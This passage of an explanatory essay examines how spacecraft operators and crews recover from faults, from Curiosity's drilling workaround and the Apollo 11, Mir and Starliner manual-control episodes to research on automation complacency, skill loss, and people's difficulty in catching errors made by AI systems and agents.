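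A full simulation with realistic sensor data would probably have exposed the mistake, because the calculated height would have stayed the same as the readings changed. The team had no time to run one, and could not test the connection from orbit because the sensor had a range of only a few kilometres.

Sending the patch was still a sensible risk. The Remote Agent's team could choose not to send its patch because the old code had already worked for most of a day, whereas Odysseus had no working altimeter without the change. The patch failed, but it left the lander no worse off. The landing is evidence that the rest of the navigation system worked well enough to land without the altimeter, not that engineers can safely rewrite flight software in two hours.

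### Curiosity: a new way to drill

Curiosity's team had time to replace the rover's whole drilling procedure. On 1 December 2016 the drill stalled because the mechanism that pushes the bit forward did not extend it. The rover detected the fault and stopped. The fault was mechanical, and engineers suspected that a brake was not releasing fully. They tested the mechanism for months, but it remained unreliable. The rest of the rover still worked, so it could keep driving and studying rocks.

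In the original method, the robotic arm pressed two posts against the rock to hold the drill steady, and the faulty mechanism then moved the bit forward between them. The team instead extended the bit past the posts, left it there and used the arm to push. This is closer to how a person uses a hand drill, and the bit can slip sideways or jam more easily. Engineers used readings from the arm's force sensor, originally included to protect the arm from excessive loads, to keep the bit straight and control the pressure.

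The team practised the method on a copy of the rover at JPL before trying it on Mars. The first attempt, in February 2018, did not go deep enough to collect a sample. The team then added the drill's hammering action, and on 20 May Curiosity drilled a hole about five centimetres deep and collected powdered rock. This was 521 Martian days (535 Earth days) after the first stall.

The team also needed a new way to deliver the powder. Previously, the rover retracted the bit and passed the powder through a device that sieved and portioned it. With the bit permanently extended, the rover had to hold it over the opening of an on-board laboratory and run the drill backwards so that powder trickled out. Gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth, so tests at JPL could not fully reproduce how the powder would fall. As with the pump, the team could not determine how much had come out just by confirming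 that the drill had turned.

The team could collect a sample without the posts or the sieve because Curiosity's arm was flexible enough for a job its designers had not planned, and because new software could change how the rover used it. LINK's pivoting thrusters gave Katalyst the same kind of freedom, but every use of them consumed propellant, whereas Curiosity could repeat a failed drilling attempt and lose little more than time.

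### Why published rescues look too successful

Published rescues overrepresent success. A space agency has good reason to celebrate a repair and much less reason to describe a failed one at length, and when a spacecraft goes silent for good there may be little to describe. Suppose operators recover from 40 out of 100 serious faults, and that detailed accounts appear for 60% of the recoveries but only 20% of the losses. A reader will find 24 successes and 12 failures, so the success rate will look like

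24 / (24 + 12) ≈ 67%

when it is really 40%.

The missing failures also make it hard to tell which methods work. Voyager 1's engineers could barely see their spacecraft's condition when they sent commands, and MAVEN's engineers had no telemetry, but only Voyager 1 was saved. Voyager 1 kept its antenna pointed at Earth throughout, which may have mattered more than its team's persistence, but someone who read only about that mission might credit the persistence. LINK's managers were unusual in discussing the faults publicly within weeks of giving up on the boost, but the accounts of its second switch failure are too brief to show whether a different repair in July would have prevented it.

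## Astronauts taking manual control

Engineers on the ground needed days to slow LINK's spin. An astronaut on board can push a hand controller within seconds of noticing a problem, with no signal delay. In most modern spacecraft, though, the controller is connected to a computer that selects which thrusters to fire. If the fault is in that computer, the thrusters or the sensors, the pilot may have no more control than the automatic system did.

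### What the hand controller is connected to

"Manual control" can mean changing the computer's target, steering through the computer or bypassing it. The Apollo lunar module allowed all three. Early in the final approach, the pilot could nudge the hand controller to move the landing point while the computer kept flying. Later, the pilot could choose the lander's tilt and rate of descent, and the computer fired the thrusters and adjusted the engine to hold them. Pushing the controller all the way to its stop bypassed the computer and sent current straight to the thruster valves.

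Astronauts who take manual control usually still steer through a computer. Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008) explain in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* that Space Shuttle pilots landed by hand, but a computer filtered their inputs before they took effect. The filter was partly meant to prevent an oscillation that pilots can cause. If a vehicle responds late, the pilot sees no effect and pushes harder. The vehicle then overshoots, the pilot corrects in the other direction, and that correction takes effect late too. After this happened on a Shuttle test flight in 1977, engineers added the filter, but the oscillation happened again on an early mission and they had to adjust the controls further.

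A pilot can bypass a faulty computer but still needs working thrusters. In March 1966 a thruster on the Gemini 8 capsule stuck open and set it spinning about once a second. Neil Armstrong shut down that whole set of thrusters and stopped the spin with the only other set, which was meant for re-entry and had its own propellant and valves.

### Apollo 11: an overloaded computer and a field of boulders

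On 20 July 1969, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were about seven minutes from landing on the Moon when their guidance computer displayed alarm 1202. They did not know what the number meant, so Armstrong asked Mission Control. Within about half a minute of the alarm, controllers told them to continue. Four more alarms with a similar meaning followed.

During the Apollo 11 landing, the lander's computer had more work than it could finish in time. A radar that was not needed for the landing was sending it meaningless signals, and handling them used more than a tenth of its capacity. The programmers had prepared for an overload, so the computer restarted, resumed the jobs that kept the lander flying, and dropped less important ones such as updating a display. The crew could see the alarm number but could not tell whether the computer would keep recovering.

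Mission Control could quickly decide to continue the landing because it had rehearsed a similar alarm about two weeks earlier. In that rehearsal, guidance officer Steve Bales stopped the simulated landing, and the team learned afterwards that it could have continued. Flight director Gene Kranz then asked for a list of every alarm and the right response to each. Jack Garman, the engineer who supported Bales, had that list at hand during the real landing. On the list, this alarm was tolerable unless it recurred continuously.

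During the Apollo 11 landing, Neil Armstrong looked out of the window and saw that the computer was taking the lander towards a large crater surrounded by boulders. The computer was working correctly, but it had no sensor that could detect boulders. Armstrong took over the steering about 150 metres above the surface, flew past the boulders and landed with less than a minute's worth of hovering propellant left. He had practised in simulators and in a jet-powered trainer that flew like the lander.

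The computer was still controlling the engine's thrust while Armstrong steered toward a safe place to land. If the overload had stopped the computer, he would have lost that help when he needed it, and the lander's backup computer was designed for aborting a landing, not completing one. The landing therefore shows how well a pilot can choose a safe place to land when the computer works, but it provides little evidence of how well a pilot could replace the computer.

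### Mir: a test that created the danger

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control, with two joysticks and a television picture from a camera on the ship. Progress ships normally docked automatically using a radar system called Kurs. Although nothing had broken down, Russian managers wanted to know whether crews could manage without Kurs, because it was expensive and came from Ukraine, by then a separate country.

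In an earlier test in March, the television picture had failed and the cargo ship had flown past the station. Engineers suspected interference from the radar, so they turned the radar off for the June test. That left Tsibliyev without measurements of distance or speed, and he had to judge both from the size of Mir on his screen, against a background of clouds. His crewmates Alexander Lazutkin and Michael Foale searched for the ship through the windows but did not see it until it was very close.

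It is hard to judge a ship's speed from the image on a screen, because an object's size on the screen is inversely proportional to its distance. When a ship is 1,000 metres away and approaching at 3 metres a second, the image grows by only about 0.3% a second. At 100 metres it grows by about 3% a second, but by then the ship is about half a minute from impact.

Errors in judging speed also have a large effect on braking, because the distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cargo ship's thrusters can slow it by 0.02 metres per second every second. From 2 metres a second it needs

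2² / (2 × 0.02) = 100 metres

to stop, and from 3 metres a second it needs

3² / (2 × 0.02) = 225 metres

If a pilot approaches the station at 3 metres a second but thinks the speed is 2, and brakes steadily from 100 metres away at the rate that would stop a craft moving at 2, the craft will hit the station at about 2.2 metres a second.

The Progress struck one of Mir's solar panels and punctured the hull of a laboratory module. The crew heard air escaping, cut the cables that ran through the module's hatch and sealed off the module before the pressure fell too far. The station lost about half its electrical power. Having a crew on board was a great advantage because nobody on Earth could have cut the cables or closed the hatch.

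Russian officials at first put most of the blame on Tsibliyev, but the people who planned the test deserve more of it. They had taken away the measurement that mattered most, so any pilot would have had to guess the speed of a seven-tonne ship. A better-practised pilot might still have braked sooner, since Tsibliyev had been in orbit since February and had last used a simulator on the ground more than four months earlier.

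### Starliner: five thrusters lost near the station

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried people for the first time in June 2024, four and a half years after the uncrewed flight that failed to reach the International Space Station because its clock was set wrong. Butch Wilmore was the commander and Suni Williams was the pilot. On 6 June, as the capsule approached the station automatically, five of its 28 small thrusters stopped working.

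Starliner's fault protection had turned off the five thrusters. After the docking, NASA's commercial crew manager Steve Stich explained that the software disabled a thruster if it produced less thrust than expected or took too long to build it up, according to SpaceNews. Disabling one bad thruster makes sense because the others can take over, but with five off, the capsule no longer had enough working thrusters in the right places.

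NASA's investigation report on Starliner, released in February 2026, describes a temporary loss of control in six degrees of freedom, which are the three directions in which a spacecraft can move and the three ways it can rotate. According to the passages quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, the capsule could not move forward, towards the station, and its control of pitch and yaw (turning the nose up or down and left or right) was degraded. The phrase therefore does not appear to mean that Starliner lost all six.

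Wilmore could feel that the thrust was weaker, but "at the time we didn't know why", he said later from the station (Felton, 2024, *Astronauts On ISS Describe Moment They Realized Something Was Wrong With Starliner*). With permission from the ground, he took over and flew by hand for about an hour. He was well prepared because he and Williams had qualified for manual control before the flight, as he told reporters (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024), and had practiced on launch day. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reports that they flew the capsule by hand for about two hours that day.

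Starliner's crew was under less time pressure than the crews on Apollo 11 and Mir. A spacecraft with a control problem has to stay outside a boundary around the International Space Station. NBC DFW reports that Mission Control called off a docking planned for 12:15 and had the crew wait about 200 metres from the station. Starliner docked at 13:34, 79 minutes late.

### What Wilmore did and what the thruster recovery did

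While Wilmore held the capsule in place, mission teams tested the disabled thrusters with short firings and restored four of the five, according to NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*. The automatic system then flew the final approach and docked.

Accounts differ on who fired the thrusters. SpaceNews credits the controllers, NBC DFW describes the astronauts and controllers working together, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach* reports that NASA had Williams fire them. All three could be right if controllers chose the tests and Williams ran them from on board.

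The report states that Starliner was "no longer capable of docking" until the team recovered some of the thrusters. Wilmore's commands went to the same thrusters as the computer's, so he could not have moved the capsule forward however skilfully he flew. He kept it steady at a safe distance while others fixed the problem. The automatic system might have done this too, but nobody tried it, so we can't tell from the flight how much difference his flying made.

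The investigators found that manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the thruster shutdowns, according to SpaceQ (2026). It could have done so, because every correction fires thrusters, and the investigators listed heavy demand for firings from the guidance system as one probable contributor.

The operators also had to decide whether to stay near the station while thrusters were failing. The report praised their decision not to back away for another attempt or return to Earth at once. Either option may look cautious, but both would have needed more work from the thrusters and could have made the problem worse. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the crew and controllers had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules, as Wall (2026) reports in *'We almost did have a really terrible day.'* He added that the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not started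 working again.

After the docking, Boeing's programme manager Mark Nappi said that the thrusters had "worked great" and that he suspected the software's limits were the cause. Investigators later concluded that the hardware probably had lost thrust. Some of the propellant was turning to vapour on its way through, and deformed Teflon parts in the valves were restricting the flow. The software had therefore responded to a real problem. Turning the thrusters back on did not fix it, but they worked for long enough to dock.

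Thrusters in the same part of the spacecraft had shut down on an uncrewed flight in 2022. Isaacman said the investigations of Starliner's earlier flights often stopped at the direct cause or accepted a problem as unexplained (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Engineers had two years to understand the fault before Wilmore and the ground team had to handle it within an hour.

Once the crew was on the station, NASA could spend months on analysis and arguments before it sent Starliner home empty in September 2024. The astronauts returned in another company's capsule the following March, after 286 days in orbit. The Space Review reports that for the empty flight, engineers disabled the software that turned off malfunctioning thrusters, so that it could not shut off thrusters the capsule still needed.

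During the descent, a thruster of a different design failed on the crew capsule, leaving only one thruster to control one direction of rotation. The report concludes that losing that thruster too would have killed any crew on board. Manual control would not have helped, because a pilot would have needed the same thruster. Keeping Wilmore and Williams off the capsule protected them from this danger.

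NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The next Starliner flight, planned for January 2027, will carry only cargo, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026). *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the capsule needs further safety redesigns before astronauts fly on it again.

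### Artemis II: flying a healthy spacecraft

The Artemis II mission, which launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon, included a planned test of manual control. About three hours after launch, the Orion capsule separated from the upper stage of its rocket, turned around automatically and stopped roughly 90 metres away. Pilot Victor Glover then flew it by hand towards a target mounted on the stage. He closed to about 9 metres, backed off and repeated the approach to a second target on the side. The exercise took about 70 minutes, according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026), and ended with an automatic burn that moved Orion away from the stage.

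Glover reported that Orion flew precisely, responding quickly in pitch and yaw but very slowly in roll, the rotation around its long axis. He also found the ride quieter than in the simulator. The test was mainly meant to gather details like these, and NASA (2026) describes it as a source of data and experience that crews cannot readily get on the ground. Engineers can now correct the simulators used to train later Orion crews, who will have to dock with lunar landers.

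The test shows much less about emergencies. Orion was working properly, the crew knew when the exercise would begin and what it would involve, and Glover could back away at any time. In an emergency, a pilot might have to take over without warning from a computer that had been flying for days, with some thrusters unavailable and no explanation. NASA cancelled another manual piloting test later in the flight to make time for propulsion system tests. That was reasonable, since a pilot depends on the propulsion system too, but it meant the mission provided less experience of manual flying.

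Starliner shows how little a test in a fully working spacecraft can predict. Test pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from one (best) to ten (worst). Wilmore said that he had never given a one in his career but was tempted to after flying Starliner on launch day. The next day, the spacecraft lost five thrusters and its handling changed. A more informative test would have the pilot fly with some thrusters deliberately disabled, at a safe distance from anything the spacecraft could hit.

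### Four flights side by side

| | Apollo 11 | Progress and Mir | Starliner | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | A radar's signals overloaded the computer | Nothing before the collision | Five thrusters | Nothing |
| What the crew could see | An alarm number, and the surface through a window | A television picture, without distance or speed | Weaker handling, without the cause | The target, on camera and through windows |
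| Time | About 7 minutes from first alarm to landing | Minutes, and seconds once the danger was clear | More than an hour | About 70 minutes, as planned |
| Practice | Simulators and a flying trainer | No simulator session for over four months | Formal qualification and two hours of flying the day before | Simulators |
| Ground's part | Judged the alarms tolerable | Planned the test with the radar off | Led the thruster recovery | Monitored the test |

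Tsibliyev was worse off than Armstrong or Wilmore in almost every row, so these cases can't show whether practice, information or time matters most. They do show that ground controllers can help or harm the outcome as much as the pilot can. On Apollo 11 and Starliner, controllers dealt with the technical fault while the pilot flew. This division of labour worked because the signal delay was short, about 1.3 seconds each way for Apollo 11 and far less for Starliner.

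### Should landings and dockings be automatic?

Engineers and astronauts have argued since the early 1960s about how much manual control crews should have. Apollo's engineers at first thought they could automate the spacecraft so fully that the crew would only have to decide whether to abort in an emergency, but the astronauts fought for more control and got it.

The Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but NASA never tested it in flight. Sim and colleagues explain that NASA considered a test too risky with so few Shuttles, and that pilots expected the system to reduce their awareness of the vehicle's behavior. The lack of a test then became a reason not to rely on the system. Automatic landing was feasible, since the Soviet Union's similar shuttle, Buran, landed automatically with nobody on board on its only orbital flight in 1988.

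Some of the resistance may be cultural. Sim and colleagues point out that the US Army landed its Shadow drones automatically, while the Air Force required human pilots to land its Predators even though the drones could land themselves.

Supporters of automation can argue that docking and landing are mostly problems of measurement and timing, which computers handle well. A computer with a working radar would not have misjudged the Progress's speed, and it does not tire or overcorrect out of impatience. Automation also saves a lot of training. A Shuttle pilot typically made 600 practice landings in a modified jet before a first spaceflight, and a commander made several thousand. This training cost millions of dollars a year. An automatic lunar lander could reduce the crew's workload and might need fewer people.

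The best argument for keeping a pilot is that the designers of an automatic system can't foresee everything, and a person can sometimes notice what they left out. Armstrong saw boulders that the computer could not detect. A pilot would probably also have rejected Schiaparelli's negative altitude estimate. Pilot training is also useful beyond routine landings, because Shuttle pilots used it to practise emergencies in which the automation might not work properly.

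Robotic landers have weakened part of the argument for having a pilot. China's Chang'e 3 hovered about 100 metres above the Moon in 2013, scanned the ground and chose a clear place to land. A modern computer could probably have avoided the boulders that Armstrong flew past. It would still be vulnerable to hazards its designers had not thought of, so the argument for a pilot now depends more on dealing with the unexpected than on any particular skill.

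Manual control also adds a risk of its own, since a pilot may take over when nothing is wrong. Suppose that an automatic docking system fails dangerously in 0.5% of dockings, and that a pilot who can take over prevents half of those accidents. Suppose also that pilots take over unnecessarily in 2% of the healthy dockings and cause an accident in 5% of those cases. The total risk is then

0.25% + (99.5% × 2% × 5%) ≈ 0.35%

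which is better than 0.5% without a pilot. If unnecessary takeovers go wrong 15% of the time, the total rises to about 0.55%, and the crew would be safer without the hand controller. These numbers are invented, and nobody has flown enough crewed dockings of one type to measure the real ones. Sim and colleagues found in 2008 that the arguments about landings were still largely qualitative.

The case for automation is stronger for docking than for landing. A spacecraft near a station can usually stop and wait, as Starliner did, while its supervisors deal with a problem. A lander's pilot may have only seconds to notice a problem the computer has missed and take over, because the lander can't stop. Better automation also means the pilot will have taken over less often before, and Sim and colleagues warn that pilots lose skill as automation does more of the work. An agency that automates landings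 to save on training must therefore either build a system that never needs a pilot to take over or keep paying for pilots to practise something they will probably never have to do.

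## Why people who supervise reliable automation struggle to take over

People who have only been supervising an automated system tend to be slower and less accurate at taking it over than people who have been running it themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and pilots who rarely fly by hand are one example. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mostly on chemical plants and similar industries.

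### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. This leaves people to monitor the system and to handle whatever the designers did not foresee.
2. People cannot monitor well for long when almost nothing happens.
3. Skills fade when people do not use them.
4. People have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

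If all four are true, the most reliable systems may need the best-trained operators, because those operators get the least practice on the job.

In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster than they do and uses more information, which is often why a company installed it.

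Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller can keep the pressure normal by opening a supply valve further as the leak grows. The operator sees normal pressure until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large.

Practice affects both control and diagnosis. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored for years may be a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

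The argument is strongest when operators have only minutes to respond. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, as Voyager 1's engineers later showed. If stopping is cheap and simple, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown, which is roughly what safe mode does. Failures that take only seconds also need an automatic response. If nobody can make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the system.

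### Lost skill, lost awareness, overtrust and slow reorientation

Four different problems can spoil a takeover, and researchers have studied each of them.

People who supervise automation can lose the skills they need to take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*. This is worrying for spacecraft operators, whose work is mostly mental.

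*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew an approach manually, and their precision differed between short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, groups that get different amounts of practice. These groups also differ in age and career, so practice may not explain the whole gap. The two results are compatible if a pilot can lose some precision and still fly well enough.

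Early evidence suggests that doctors who use AI may also lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared the three months before the change with the three months after, so a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

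Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, to help with it. When the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening, took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought people had most likely lost awareness because they had been processing information passively instead of working things out. Those who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

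Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who monitored an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. They missed many more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. People may therefore overtrust automation partly as a way of coping with a heavy workload, since not checking a system that seems dependable saves effort.

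Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what a system is doing before taking over. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator and found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Larger systems can take much longer to understand. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

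Practice can restore a pilot's skill, but a pilot who has not been watching the instruments still has to find out what the aircraft is doing.

### Finding faults in a simulated space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested several of these problems together. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until something broke. The student then had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Each repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand.

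One group of 14 students worked without help throughout. The other three groups, of 14 students each, had a computer aid during the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. The aid only diagnosed the fault for one group. For another, it also listed what to do, and for the third, it also carried out those actions once the student agreed.

While the aids were available, correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100%. Students with the most automated aid ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups.

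In the last block, all the students worked without an aid again. Those whose aid had only given diagnoses or advice kept the oxygen level in range considerably better than they had in the first block, while those with the most automated aid did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this weak evidence of a loss of skill, and it may not show one at all. Students with the less automated aids had spent two more hours controlling the system by hand during faults, so practice may explain the difference.

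Near the end of the fourth block, the aid misdiagnosed one fault, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the incorrect diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students working without an aid got that fault wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that they should check its diagnoses.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than those who missed it. A rule that operators must look at the evidence before approving a decision may therefore fail even if everyone follows it.

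More automation did not make students significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, with a version of the same simulator, even found that people with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better after it failed. But that aid gave them a fixed time to veto its actions, and Manzey and colleagues point out that this difference in time pressure makes the result hard to interpret.

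Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a clearer trade-off with another space task, steering a simulated robotic arm. As automation took over later stages of the task, the 36 participants performed better and had less work to do, but they did much worse when the automation failed.

### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, and treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, which ranges from −1 if performance got worse with every step up in automation to 1 if it improved with every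 step.

The life-support experiment shows how this works. Three aids make three pairs to compare. Return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do when automation stops and they must take over, was worse for the most automated aid than for each of the other two. Those two tied with each other. All three pairs differ in automation, but only two differ in performance, and both go in the wrong direction, so

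tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

This relationship looks very strong, although Manzey and colleagues had called the effect weak. The pooled figures are based on rankings of which condition did better, so they measure how consistent the pattern is, not how much performance people lose.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 |
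| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation generally helped operators while it worked but hurt their performance when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence for the harm is thinner and less consistent than the evidence for the benefit. Nine experiments measured how well people performed after returning to manual control. With more automation, their performance was worse in five experiments, practically unchanged in three, and better in one.

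### A boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues suggested that the risk rises sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the average correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves must keep track of the situation to choose well. If a computer chooses, they can stop keeping track without any immediate penalty.

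The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students whose aid recommended actions did well after losing it, and only the group whose aid also carried out the actions got worse. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found something similar with 30 people, who recovered less well when automation carried out the task for them but had better situation awareness when it made the decisions.

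Whether a computer only provides information or also recommends an action may matter more when it gives bad advice than when it stops working. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which airline pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids made the pilots' decisions worse when the information was wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. This gives designers some reason to leave the choice of action to people, but the evidence that people should keep carrying out part of the work is at least as good.

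### The objection from realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning object that these results may not apply to professionals in complex workplaces. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Only one of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance used experienced professionals (air traffic controllers), and its correlation was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that engineers can use such rankings to design anything. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the idea of levels of automation useful, nobody said yes.

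*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test of the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of automation and had to handle a pressure-relief valve that failed to close. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness.

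Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system did not.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what those readings were.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off.
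- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios to increase the experiment's statistical power and again found no effect on response time or performance.

The criticism about the valve is weaker for spacecraft than it might be elsewhere, because equipment often breaks while the software runs as designed, as Starliner's thrusters did, and operators must handle that too. The nuclear experiment is less relevant to a case like the Remote Agent, where the automation itself stalled. The criticism of the awareness measure is stronger, because an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing that it is open.

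Wickens and colleagues also point out that aircraft accident investigators often name lost awareness and similar problems as possible causes. Accident reports show that experienced crews can have these problems, but they leave out flights where the crew took over successfully, so they can't show how common the problems are or whether more automation makes them worse. The pooled correlations are a reasonable warning about people who are new to a system. Nobody has good evidence yet of how large the effect is for trained crews, and it could be small.

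### Recent experiments on people correcting AI

The newest experiments test whether people correct an AI system's mistakes, and their results resemble those of the life-support experiment. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct the same unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers tested simple procedures to help them, such as having them consider arguments for both possible answers. Seeing both sides helped when the AI was wrong, but neither procedure improved overall accuracy. In one experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research online, even when those answers were wrong.

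The researchers also re-examined earlier work that had seemed more promising and concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI on the rest. This works as long as people know things that the AI doesn't, but it offers less protection as the AI improves. Bainbridge had seen the same difficulty with computers that made better decisions than the operators who were supposed to check them.

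AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves and produce long records that somebody has to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduces a new display for people checking an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with the display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is still useful, because people sometimes need longer to verify an AI system's work than to do the task themselves.

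*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) separates three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. Grading an essay or judging an answer is closest to auditing. The experiments with teachers and with AI answers are therefore good evidence that people miss errors in finished work, but weaker evidence about whether people could take control of an agent halfway through a task.

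### When more automation is worth it

Worse recovery does not by itself make more automation a bad idea. Suppose that an automated system fails once in every 1,000 operations, and that operators recover from 90% of the failures. Over 10,000 operations there are 10 failures, of which

10 × 10% = 1

is not recovered. Now suppose that a more automated version does the routine work better but reduces successful recovery to 60%. The number of unrecovered failures becomes

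10 × 40% = 4

so the extra automation adds 3 unrecovered failures per 10,000 operations, and its routine gains have to outweigh them. If it also prevents five equally serious accidents in routine operation, it is worth having. If it only saves the operators some time, and each unrecovered failure destroys a spacecraft, it probably isn't.

The result also depends on how often the new version fails. If operators recovered from 60% of failures, it would have to fail only once in 4,000 operations, a quarter as often as the old version, to bring unrecovered failures back down to one in 10,000. But operators would see fewer failures and might get worse at handling them. If recovery fell to 20%, the new version would have to fail only once in 8,000 operations to keep unrecovered failures at that rate. At one failure in 10,000, it would do as well as the old version even if operators never recovered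 from a failure.

A large enough gain in reliability can therefore make up for any loss of human skill, if the gain is real. Designers can seldom show that a system reduces rare failures until it has been in use for a long time. Gains in routine work can be uncertain too. Randomised trials found that AI helps doctors detect more growths in the bowel, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that studies of everyday practice have since cast doubt on this benefit.

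### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Simulator practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. It works best for faults that trainers can foresee. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need to practise general strategies for diagnosing problems. A simple simulator can teach people how a system behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

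Training can also reduce overtrust if it includes automation failures. Manzey and colleagues describe experiments by Bahner and colleagues in which people checked a diagnostic aid less thoroughly if it had never failed during their training. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, a failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. Trainers can easily add a few failures to a simulation. None of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled included such training, so the pooled results may underestimate how well operators who receive it would perform.

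Adding failures to the real system for the same purpose would be a mistake. Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system, and people who don't trust a computer aid may do all the work themselves and check the computer as well.

Some evidence suggests that periodic manual work helps people notice when automation fails. In a flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) automated a monitoring task but had some participants do it manually for ten minutes halfway through. Afterwards, these participants detected more automation failures than those whose task stayed automated throughout. The experiment did not test whether they could repair the failures.

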